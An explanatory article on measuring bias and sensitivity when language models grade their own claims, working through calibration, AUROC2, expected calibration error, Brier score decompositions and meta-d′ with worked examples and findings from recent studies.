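# Bias and sensitivity when language models grade their own claims

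## What are bias and sensitivity in a model's self-grading?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mix sound statements with invented ones, and the two read much alike. An easy way to look for the invented ones is a self-audit, in which someone asks the model to grade the claims it has just made, using a confidence score or a label such as "supported" or "fabricated". In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) found that a model's self-audits could rank its own outputs fairly well by how much was invented. But across the 12 models compared, those that reported fewer errors tended to make more.

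The two findings can both be true because a self-audit can go wrong in two ways, and a model can have one problem without the other. It may be biased, meaning that it reports too many or too few errors overall (the word has nothing to do with prejudice here). Or it may have poor sensitivity, meaning that it doubts correct claims and misses false ones.

### Two tasks, two ways to fail

Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers distinguish between answering a question (the type-1 task) and judging whether that answer is right (the type-2 task). *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes experiments on GPT-5 and two other models that use both tasks. Each model read a sentence and decided whether its tone was positive or negative (type 1), then rated its confidence in that decision on a five-point scale (type 2).

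Type-2 ability is usually called metacognition, but people who work on language models use that word for almost any routine in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition in their review of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*. The narrow sense that matters for self-audits is how a model's grades of its own claims correspond to whether those claims are right.

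*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) sets out the standard terms. Metacognitive bias is a general tendency to report high or low confidence, regardless of whether the answers are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the confidence ratings for right and wrong answers are plotted as two groups on the same scale, sensitivity is the distance between the groups and bias is how high or low they both sit. When both groups move up the scale by the same amount, the model reports more confidence in everything, but its ratings are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

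The same distinction applies when the model gives labels instead of scores. A model that flags doubtful claims has a threshold for how much doubt it needs before flagging one. Suppose a model makes 100 claims and 30 of them are wrong. With a high threshold it might flag 12 claims, 10 of them wrong. With a low threshold it might flag 51, of which 26 are wrong. Its self-reported error rate rises from 12% to 51%, while the true rate stays at 30%. The model can produce both results from the same ordering of claims, from most to least doubtful, just by flagging further down the list.

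Sensitivity also depends on how good the model is at the task. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who guesses on every trial of a two-choice test. Half the answers are right, but only by chance, so the person can't tell which ones. Someone who performs well has more information for judging their answers. Psychologists therefore use the term metacognitive efficiency for sensitivity relative to what performance on the task makes possible. A statistic called meta-d′ attempts to correct for performance. Without such a correction, a stronger model can look more self-aware than a weaker one merely because it is better at answering questions.

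Machine-learning researchers use "discrimination" for what psychologists call sensitivity, which means giving right claims higher confidence than wrong ones. They use "calibration" for agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct claims. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe the test for calibration as checking whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

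Bias is one cause of bad calibration, but a model can be badly calibrated without being biased overall. The two concepts are close, and both Fleming and Lau and Servajean and Servajean treat the terms as near-synonyms. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and assigns confidence at random, 90% to half its answers and 50% to the other half. Its average confidence is 70%, so it is neither overconfident nor underconfident overall. But each half of its answers is right 70% of the time, so the model is overconfident by 20 points on one half and underconfident by 20 points on the other, and the two errors cancel in the average.

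### Perfect at one, hopeless at the other

Servajean and Servajean describe an extreme case in which a model gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Its sensitivity is perfect, since discarding every answer below 100% removes all the wrong ones and none of the right ones. But if it gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, it is very badly calibrated, because its average confidence is 99.6% and its accuracy is 60%.

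A model with the same accuracy could instead state 60% confidence for every answer. Its calibration would be perfect, because exactly 60% of its answers are right, but its sensitivity would be zero. A user with time to check only 100 answers would get no help in choosing which 100. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) uses this possibility to argue that a good calibration score alone doesn't show whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

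Bad calibration is easier to repair than zero sensitivity. The model that says 100% for right answers and 99% for wrong ones misleads a reader who takes its scores at face value. But an outsider who checks a sample of answers will soon notice the pattern and can then read "99%" as "wrong" without changing the model. Reinterpreting the scores won't help with the model that always says 60%, because right and wrong answers get the same score.

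Real models fall between these extremes. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, show results for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on multiple-choice questions. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher confidence about 78% of the time, which is moderate sensitivity. The model was also overconfident, meaning that its confidence was higher than its accuracy.

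### Stated confidence, token probabilities and labels

So far, "confidence" has meant any grade a model gives itself. Researchers collect these grades in three ways, and the choice of method matters a good deal.

The most direct kind of self-grade is stated confidence, where someone asks the model how confident it is in its answer. In a typical prompt, from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model sees a question and its own earlier answer. It must reply with one of ten verbal classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), with no reasoning or explanation.

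Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities, without asking the model to state it. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability it gave "B". For a longer answer, the researcher can average over the tokens. Steyvers and Peters also describe a hybrid, P(true), in which the model first answers and is then asked separately whether that answer is true. The score is the probability it gives "true" as against "false". All of these methods require access to token probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide, and this is a large part of why stated confidence is so popular.

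Labeling each claim suits longer texts. Sun and colleagues gave each model three facts about a user and a task such as describing the user's home. They then showed the model its own response and had it list every claim about the user and label each one as grounded in the facts, a reasonable inference, a stereotype or a fabrication. If the model knows only that the user is a software engineer, then "your apartment has a modern and functional design" is a stereotype. A label carries less information than a score because it shows which side of the model's threshold a claim fell on, but not how close the claim was to that threshold.

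We have no strong reason to expect a model's token probabilities and its stated confidence to agree. A token probability reflects how likely certain words are at a given point in a text. A correct answer can have a low probability because there are many other ways to phrase it, and a popular misconception can have a high one. Stated confidence is generated text, so everything that shapes a model's style also shapes the confidence it states. Steyvers and Peters suggest that training on human preferences discourages expressions of doubt, since people tend to prefer answers without them.

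In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internals researchers can inspect. Six token-probability measures combined explained only 10% of the variation in the model's stated confidence, while its internal activity just after the end of the answer explained 38%. They conclude that stated confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the answer rather than a readout of the signal that produced it. Stated and token-probability confidence can also differ in level. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token-probability confidence on the same items.

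*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) compared the two signals on machine translation in two models. It found that the signals performed about equally well, yet had little to no correlation with each other. Two signals can therefore each carry some information about quality and still point to different outputs as doubtful.

Steyvers and Peters, reviewing the work available in 2025, judged token-based measures more sensitive than stated confidence. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions and found that stated confidence ranked answers less well than token probability in both English and African languages, but was clearly worse calibrated only in the African languages.

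Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, give a reason to distrust any general verdict on whether token probability or stated confidence is the better measure. Using five small open models and four sets of questions, they held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring its token probability. After a bare question, a right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one 57% of the time on average. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the figure was 76%. Stated confidence was higher for the right answer 70% of the time in both cases, so it did better than token probability after the bare question and worse after the original prompt.

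Their averages also show that, in real data, bias and sensitivity can change while average calibration error stays the same. That error, the average gap between token-based confidence and accuracy, was 0.31 in both set-ups. But the scores were mostly too low after the bare question, whereas after the original prompt they were too high in all 20 combinations of model and question set, and sensitivity was higher.

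### Answers, claims and whole responses

What the model is grading also matters. The clearest case is a single answer to a single question with an answer key. Most of the psychological methods assume something like this, and Liu and colleagues point out that they extend less directly to open-ended text, where right and wrong are harder to determine.

Before a model can grade the claims in a longer text, the text must be split into claims, and two graders may split it differently. One may count "a sunny flat full of plants" as one claim, the other as two or three. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the self-audit and the outside judge produced different lists of claims, which couldn't be matched claim by claim.

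The evidence of good ranking within a model concerns whole responses. When a model flags a large share of the claims in one response, the judge tends to flag a large share of the claims there too. This doesn't show that the model can identify which claims it invented, because it could get the same result by flagging more claims whenever the task encourages invention.

One can reduce a model's self-audits to a single number, the share of its claims that it flags. Fleming and Lau discuss a human equivalent, in which someone rates their own memory from 1 to 10 and then takes a memory test. If the rating is too high, the person may be reluctant to give themselves a low mark (bias) or may be unable to notice when their memory fails (sensitivity). A single rating cannot separate the two. Separating them requires a judgment for each trial, paired with that trial's outcome. A model's self-reported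 error rate has the same defect, because it shows how many claims the model flagged but not which ones.

### From psychophysics to language models

The distinction is much older than language models. Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow collected confidence ratings in experiments on perception in the 1880s. In 1911 the psychologist Vivian Henmon reported that confidence and accuracy generally went together, but that "the degree of confidence is not a reliable index of accuracy".

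These early researchers had no way to separate a cautious temperament from poor self-knowledge. Signal detection theory provided one in the 1950s. It describes an observer who must decide whether a faint signal is present, and it separates how well the observer can detect signals from how willing the observer is to say "yes". In 1959 Frank Clarke, Theodore Birdsall and Wilson Tanner applied the same analysis to observers' confidence in their own responses, which is where the type-1 and type-2 labels come from. Calibration developed separately, in the study of probability forecasts, especially weather forecasts. Fleming and Lau brought the two traditions together in their 2014 review.

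In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed that language models could often tell which questions they had answered correctly. Steyvers and Peters then described such results in the terms psychologists use, and Cacioli applied signal detection theory more fully, treating each model as an observer. Cacioli calls the mapping "functional, not literal". One difference is that a language model judges an answer it generated itself, whereas a person in a detection experiment judges a stimulus that someone else supplies.

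A model doesn't need inner experience to have bias and sensitivity. Measuring them requires only the confidence attached to each claim and whether the claim was right. Fleming and Lau stress that even in people, sensitivity is scored against the world, not against what the person experienced. Someone who vividly hallucinates a target and confidently reports it scores lower, even though the experience was real. Van Duijn and colleagues also hold that metacognition can in principle exist without consciousness. A spam filter that attaches a score to each of its classifications has a bias and a sensitivity in the same sense.

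## How are calibration and discrimination computed?

Suppose a model makes ten claims and states its confidence in each. Six are right, with confidences of 95, 90, 90, 80, 70 and 60%. Four are wrong, with confidences of 90, 70, 60 and 50%. Ten claims are too small a sample to judge a real model, but they let us work out every standard measure by hand, and the arithmetic is the same for ten thousand.

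The scores give some information about which claims are right, since the right claims average about 81% and the wrong ones 67.5%. But they are far from perfect. One wrong claim has a score of 90%, higher than the scores of half of the right claims.

### The type-2 ROC curve

The simplest way to use the scores is to pick a threshold and trust every claim at or above it. With a threshold of 90%, a reader would trust three of the six right claims and one of the four wrong ones. Fleming and Lau call the first share (50%) the type-2 hit rate and the second (25%) the type-2 false-alarm rate. If the scores help tell right claims from wrong ones, the hit rate should be higher than the false-alarm rate.

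One pair of rates depends on where the reader happened to put the threshold. The remedy is to try every score the model used.

| Trust claims at or above | Right claims trusted | Wrong claims trusted | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 17% | 0% |
| 90% | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 4 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 5 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 83% | 50% |
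| 60% | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 50% | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |

The type-2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. It starts from zero on both, and straight lines join the points. The area under the curve, AUROC2, is the usual measure of sensitivity. Scores assigned at random would give a diagonal line on average, with an area of 0.5. Scores that put every right claim above every wrong one would give a curve that goes straight up the left side and then along the top, with an area of 1.

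Here the area splits into four vertical strips of equal width. The average height of the curve is 33% in the first strip, 75% in the second, 92% in the third and 100% in the fourth. The mean of the four is 0.75.

We can get the same number without drawing anything. There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a right claim with a wrong one. A pair earns one point if the right claim has the higher score, half a point if the scores tie, and nothing otherwise. The right claim at 95% beats all four wrong ones and earns 4 points. The two right claims at 90% earn 3.5 each, because each ties with the wrong claim at 90% and beats the other three. The right claims at 80, 70 and 60% earn 3, 2.5 and 1.5. The total is 18 out of 24, or 0.75. So AUROC2 is the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

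The two methods agree because each strip under the curve corresponds to one wrong claim, and the strip's average height is the share of right claims that score higher than that claim, counting ties as half. For the wrong claim at 90%, one of the six right claims scores higher and two tie, so the average height is 2/6, or 33%.

An overseer can also use the same table to catch errors. Flagging every claim with confidence below 80% catches three of the four wrong claims, a flag hit rate of 75%. It also flags two of the six right ones, a flag false-alarm rate of 33%. Plotting these flag rates instead flips the curve but leaves the area under it the same. The cautious and liberal models in the earlier example, which flagged 12 and 51 of 100 claims, correspond to two points on one such curve.

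### Mean gap, expected calibration error and Brier score

The simplest measure of bias is mean confidence minus accuracy. The ten scores average 75.5%, and 60% of the claims are right, so the model is overconfident by 15.5 points.

Since overconfidence on some claims can cancel underconfidence on others, researchers usually report expected calibration error (ECE) instead. They sort the claims into groups (bins) with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right claims in each bin, drop the sign, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of claims. If each distinct score gets its own bin, the ten claims look like this:

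| Stated confidence | Claims | Share right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 100% | −5 |
| 90% | 3 | 67% | +23 |
| 80% | 1 | 100% | −20 |
| 70% | 2 | 50% | +20 |
| 60% | 2 | 50% | +10 |
| 50% | 1 | 0% | +50 |

The weighted average of the gaps, without their signs, is 20.5 points, so the ECE is 0.205.

That figure depends on the bins. With the same scores in bins ten points wide, the claim at 95% joins the three at 90%, its underconfidence offsets some of their overconfidence, and ECE falls to 0.195. With two bins split at 75%, it falls to 0.155. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that binning can conceal opposite errors within a bin. The problem is worse for language models because they reuse a few numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), most of GPT-5.2's scores on a standard exam benchmark clustered on values such as 90, 95 and 100, and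 going from 10 bins to 20 changed its ECE by about 13% of its value.

Small samples also inflate ECE. Every gap counts as positive, so chance fluctuations in the bins tend to add up instead of cancelling. Three of the six bins above hold a single claim, so the share of correct claims in each can only be 0 or 100%. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured the effect by drawing random subsets from a set of 771 test items. Average ECE was 0.263 with 50 items and 0.240 with 500, and it varied about five times as much between subsets of 50 as between subsets of 500. A good part of the 0.205 in our example is probably due to the small sample.

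The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each claim's stated probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The right claim at 95% contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, and the wrong claim at 90% contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The average over the ten claims is 0.222.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Brier score, unlike ECE, is a "proper scoring rule", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. The earlier model that assigns 60% to every claim has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.222 of our model, whose scores are overconfident but informative.

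### Removing the bias

Subtracting 15.5 points from every score would give the right claims 79.5, 74.5, 74.5, 64.5, 54.5 and 44.5%, and the wrong ones 74.5, 54.5, 44.5 and 34.5%. The last column of this table adds the model that assigns 60% to every claim.

| | Original scores | After subtracting 15.5 | Always 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | +15.5 points | 0 | 0 |
| ECE (one bin per score) | 0.205 | 0.134 | 0 |
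| Brier score | 0.222 | 0.198 | 0.240 |
| AUROC2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Subtracting the bias from every score lowers the Brier score by exactly the square of the bias. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) starts from the identity that explains this: the Brier score equals the variance of the difference between score and outcome, plus the squared difference between their means. Subtracting the bias leaves the variance unchanged and sets the second term to zero. Here that term is 0.155² = 0.024, which is the drop from 0.222 to 0.198.

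ECE doesn't fall to zero, because the subtraction only fixes the average. The 80% confidence in the correct claim was already too low, and the subtraction lowers it further.

AUROC2 stays at 0.75, as it would under any strictly increasing rescaling, not only subtraction. Let g be such a rescaling, so that whichever claim had the higher score before still has the higher score after. Take a right claim with score x and a wrong one with score y. If x was greater than y, g(x) is greater than g(y). If they were equal, they are still equal, and if x was smaller, g(x) is smaller. Each pair therefore contributes the same one, half or zero points as before, so the total can't change.

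The rule has to be strictly increasing. Rounding scores to the nearest 20 points, or capping them at 80%, would create ties between scores that used to differ.

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* shows the same thing on real data. Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method that passes the scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, cut ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05 without changing the order of the answers. A model that declined the questions it was least confident about until its error rate was as low as in English could still answer only about 7.5% of the questions in those languages. Training can also improve one measure alone. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) rewarded an open model, Qwen3-8B, for good Brier scores, and its ECE fell but its AUROC2 didn't rise.

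Because of this invariance, AUROC2 doesn't measure what a given score means. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a Microsoft model was severely overconfident on medical questions, with an ECE of 0.331, despite an AUROC2 of 0.811. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), Solar Decide was slightly better than Kev 4B at ranking its answers, with an AUROC2 of 0.811 compared with 0.784. But among answers given at least 90% confidence, Solar Decide got 10.8% wrong (110 of 1,017) and Kev 4B got only 3.0% wrong (6 of 199). A user who trusts every answer at that confidence level would be safer with Kev 4B despite its lower AUROC2, though they would have far fewer answers to trust.

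### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score depends on both bias and sensitivity. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard way to separate their contributions. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra in a few lines.

Take all the claims with the same stated confidence p, and let q be the share of them that are right. Each right claim has a squared error of (1 − p)² and each wrong one p². The average for the group is

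q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q.

Adding and subtracting q² turns this into

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for giving a confidence of p instead of q. The second would remain even if the model had given q, because no single number can perfectly forecast every claim in a group that contains both right and wrong ones. For the three claims at 90%, p is 0.9 and q is 0.667, so the terms are 0.054 and 0.222.

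Next, average over the groups, weighting each by its size, and write a for overall accuracy. The average of q(1 − q) equals a(1 − a) minus the average of (q − a)². So the whole score is

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where

- reliability is the weighted average of (p − q)², the squared gap between stated confidence and the share right;
- resolution is the weighted average of (q − a)², which measures how much the groups differ from overall accuracy;
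- uncertainty is a(1 − a), which depends only on how many claims are right.

The name "reliability" is misleading, because lower values are better. For the ten claims, the terms are 0.0556 − 0.0733 + 0.24, which gives 0.222, as before. Subtracting 15.5 points from every score lowers reliability to 0.0316 but does not change the other two terms, because the same claims still share a score.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that reliability and resolution are also differences between the Brier scores of three sets of forecasts. The model's own forecasts score 0.222. Replacing each forecast with the share of its group that was actually right gives 0.167, and forecasting 60% for every claim gives 0.24. Reliability is the first score minus the second, which is how much perfect recalibration would improve the model's score. Resolution is the third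 score minus the second, which is how much the recalibrated groups improve on a constant forecast of 60%.

With so few claims, the second forecaster looks better than it is. It turns a score of 80% into 100%, because the only claim at 80% happened to be right, and a score of 90% into 67%. Siegert notes that this method of recalibrating has problems when there are nearly as many distinct scores as forecasts. Putting scores into wider bins helps, but then the terms no longer add up exactly. With the two bins split at 75%, they come to 0.228 instead of 0.222.

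One calibration number can't separate the two failings. Suppose two models each make ten claims and get six right. The first assigns 60% to every claim, while the second assigns 100% to each right claim and 77.5% to each wrong one. Both have a Brier score of 0.24. Reliability and resolution are both zero for the first model and both 0.24 for the second, so they cancel in each case. As in the earlier example of 100% and 99%, reinterpreting the scores would fix only the second model.

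ECE is no better for this purpose. A model that assigned 75.5% to all ten claims would have an ECE of 0.155, the same as our original model with two bins, but its AUROC2 would be 0.5 instead of 0.75.

This happens with real confidence signals too. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three signals on the same 842 test questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than a signal the paper calls behavioral consensus, but behavioral consensus had twice the resolution and the best Brier score of the three, at 0.147. Choosing between the two by ECE would therefore have favored the one that was worse at finding errors. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the overall accuracy, like a weather forecaster who predicts the average chance of rain every day.

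Cacioli makes the same case against ECE with two small open models, but the example is weaker than the argument because two measures of discrimination rank the models differently. On trivia questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.089 and Mistral-7B-Instruct 0.112. Cacioli's main sensitivity measure, which assumes bell-shaped distributions of evidence, was 1.39 for Llama and 1.97 for Mistral, and Cacioli concludes that Mistral discriminates better and only needs a different threshold. However, the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't need that assumption, was higher for Llama (0.773) than for Mistral (0.713). Cacioli also found that Mistral's score on the main measure dropped to roughly 1.5 with different bins.

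Resolution and AUROC2 also measure different things. Resolution depends on how much the groups differ, regardless of direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a classifier that is always exactly wrong has the highest possible resolution. For example, a model that gave 0% confidence to every right claim and 100% to every wrong one would have perfect resolution but an AUROC2 of zero.

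### What AUROC2 still depends on

AUROC2 is free of bias in the sense just proved, but besides how well a model judges its own work, it also depends on which questions the model is asked, how well it answers them, and how many distinct scores it uses.

The mix of questions matters most. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) describes a hypothetical person who faces an even mixture of impossible and trivially easy trials. The person guesses on the impossible trials with low confidence and gets half right, then answers the easy ones with high confidence and gets them all right. Pair counting gives an AUROC2 of 0.83, even though the person can tell only which trials were hard and has no idea which guesses were lucky.

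Rahnev and Fleming also measured the effect by reanalyzing data from 31 people who judged which of two brief displays contained a patch of higher contrast. Including trials at every contrast level, instead of only the most common one, raised AUROC2 by 0.034, although people's performance on the task was about the same. The increase was modest, but the experiment kept difficulty within a fairly narrow range, and question sets for language models often vary more in difficulty.

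*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are right, and all ten have a score of 1. One response to the second is right, and all ten have a score of 0. Over all 20 responses, the AUROC2 is 0.9. Within each question it is 0.5, because all ten responses have the same score.

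Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the formula that connects these figures:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC.

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both responses answer the same question. In the example from Zhou and colleagues, 18 of the 100 pairs do, and they contribute 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09. The right response has the higher score in 81 of the other 82 pairs, which adds 0.81, for a total of 0.9.

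If a benchmark asks each question only once, as most do, λ is zero. The AUROC2 then comes entirely from comparisons between different questions, and a model could do well just by recognizing hard ones. Bulut used only problem difficulty to predict which of 192,000 responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were right, and got an AUROC of 0.873. That is higher than many published figures for confidence scores, so a high AUROC2 alone is weak evidence that a model can spot errors in particular answers.

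Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of ranking in five models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, using four measures based on token probabilities. All 20 combinations of model and measure were better at separating questions the model tended to get right from those it tended to get wrong than at separating right from wrong responses to the same question. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, separating responses to the same question was close to chance. Recognizing hard questions helps someone decide what to check, but it doesn't help them choose between several answers to one question.

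The question mix also complicates comparisons between groups. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, AUROC2 from token probabilities was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in African languages on translations of the same exam questions. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the English AUROC2 fell to 0.54, below the 0.60 for African languages. When the comparison paired questions of equal difficulty in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on how the study measured difficulty and weighted the questions. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every difficulty level, so this adjustment couldn't separate the effect of worse self-assessment from that of harder questions.

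Task ability also affects AUROC2, because a weaker model guesses more often. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) simulated observers whose confidence reports were equally noisy but whose task performance differed. AUROC2 rose with task performance, a problem that meta-d′ addresses.

Finally, AUROC2 depends on ties. If a model gives 95% confidence to almost every answer, most pairs are ties worth half a point each, and the few remaining scores determine the result. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROC2 values between 0.527 and 0.683 for models that gave the top score to nearly every answer. All of the apparent sensitivity came from the 3 to 13% of answers with lower scores. Such a model's scores could help an overseer only with those few answers.

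Ties also make AUROC2 depend on the threshold for reporting high confidence. Suppose our model gave only two labels, "sure" and "unsure". If it used "sure" for every claim above 75%, its AUROC2 would be 0.71. If it used "sure" only for claims at 90% or higher, its AUROC2 would be 0.63, although the underlying order of the claims is the same. Fleming and Lau make a similar objection to simple correlations between confidence and accuracy, which change with a person's general tendency to report high confidence. The proof that AUROC2 is free of bias covers rescaled scores but not scores reduced to a yes-or-no label, and self-audits with labels such as "supported" and "fabricated" come close to that.

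### Both measures in a medical study

Nazzal (August 2026) measured bias and sensitivity together in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*. The model had to decide whether an invented patient's memory problems came from probable Alzheimer-type decline or from depression, and give its confidence from 0 to 100. Nazzal wrote 45 cases that varied in how strongly the evidence favored one diagnosis and in whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Each case appeared with three differently worded prompts, making 135 trials. In 27 of them the evidence was evenly balanced, so they had no right answer, which left 108 to score.

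The main subject was gpt-4.1-nano, a small, now old OpenAI model. It got 93.5% of the diagnoses right with an average confidence of 78.4%, so it was underconfident by about 15 points. Its ECE was 0.151, its Brier score 0.077 and its AUROC2 0.876.

A single score can be misleading. A model that gave 93.5% as its confidence every time would have no sensitivity, but its Brier score would be 0.061, better than gpt-4.1-nano's 0.077. The underconfidence accounts for 0.023 of gpt-4.1-nano's score. Without it, the score would have been about 0.054, which is better than 0.061.

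The ECE misses a more serious problem, the model's overconfidence on one type of case. The ECE equals the overall gap between accuracy and confidence, which can happen only if no bin was noticeably overconfident. But when Nazzal grouped the trials by type of case instead of by confidence, the model was overconfident by 28 points in cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline and some conflicting signs of depression. It was right in only four of these nine trials, with an average confidence of 72.8%. The bins didn't show this because they combined these trials with others of similar confidence, which were nearly always right.

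Nazzal also checked whether confidence merely reflected how easy a case was. After adjusting for the strength and quality of the evidence and for the prompt, confidence was still about 5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This is some evidence of sensitivity beyond recognizing hard cases, but the model made only seven errors, and they came from at most five distinct cases, since each case appeared three times. Each error is in a seventh of the pairs of right and wrong answers, so changing the confidence of a single wrong answer could move AUROC2 by as much as 0.14.

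The comparison with other OpenAI models has the same weakness. The error counts below follow from the accuracy figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors in 108 trials | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 93.5% | 7 | 0.876 |
| gpt-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 |
| gpt-5.5 | 100% | 0 | undefined |

Nazzal concludes that sensitivity doesn't simply improve with newer or stronger models. That may be right, but the difference between gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1-nano could easily be chance, because it rests on only four errors from one model and seven from the other. (In the comparison itself, Nazzal gives gpt-4.1-nano a slightly different accuracy and AUROC2, 94.4% and 0.873.) The low figure for gpt-5-nano is based on more errors, but that model was also much worse at the task, which would lower its AUROC2 anyway.

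AUROC2 can't be computed for gpt-5.5 because it made no errors, so there were no pairs to count. Its bias is still easy to measure, since it was right every time with an average confidence of 78.6%. Two GPT-6 models in the rheumatology study also made too few errors on one set of exam questions for their sensitivity to be estimated. As models improve, researchers will need harder questions to measure sensitivity, and their choice of questions will affect the result.

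## When can meta-d′ correct for task ability?

In Nazzal's comparison, gpt-5-nano's low AUROC2 could mean that it judges its own answers poorly, or only that it was bad at the task. Psychologists have the same problem when they study people, and meta-d′ is their standard solution. It works fairly well when the task is a choice between two answers, but it has no clear meaning when a model writes freely.

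### Why better performance raises AUROC2

In Servajean and Servajean's sentiment task, a model decides whether a sentence is positive or negative. Signal detection theory assumes that each sentence gives the model evidence in the form of a single number, which is higher the more positive the sentence seems. The numbers for positive and negative sentences form two overlapping bell curves of the same width, with the negative curve centered lower. The model answers "positive" when the evidence is above a threshold and "negative" when it is below. The distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well the model can tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

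The theory's ideal observer bases its confidence on the same evidence, and is more confident the further that evidence is from the threshold. It makes an error when a sentence's evidence falls on the wrong side of the threshold. If the curves are far apart, evidence on the wrong side is rarely far from the threshold, so most errors come with low confidence. If the curves overlap heavily, errors are almost as far from the threshold as right answers, so confidence does little to separate them.

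For an ideal observer with its threshold halfway between the curves and a finely graded confidence scale, the theory gives these values:

| d′ | Share of answers right | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

The observer makes the best possible use of its evidence in every row, so its self-monitoring is equally good throughout. AUROC2 rises only because the observer gets better at the task. A model with an AUROC2 of 0.80 could therefore have ideal self-monitoring if its d′ is 2, or be well short of ideal if its d′ is 3.

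### Computing d′ and the threshold

We can't see the evidence directly, but we can estimate d′ from the answers. Suppose a model reads 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative sentences. It answers "positive" to 841 of the positive ones (a hit rate of 84.1%) and to 159 of the negative ones (a false-alarm rate of 15.9%). These are type-1 rates, which describe the model's answers about the sentences rather than its confidence in those answers.

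The function z turns each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. About 84.1% of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its center, so z(84.1%) is 1. In the same way, z(15.9%) is −1, and z(50%) is 0. The two formulas are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

Here d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. The criterion c, signal detection theory's term for the threshold, is 0, so it lies halfway between the curves.

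Suppose another model answers "positive" to 933 of the positive sentences and 309 of the negative ones. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is again 2, but c is −0.5. This model can tell the sentences apart as well as the other one, and it gets fewer right (81% instead of 84%) only because it answers "positive" too readily.

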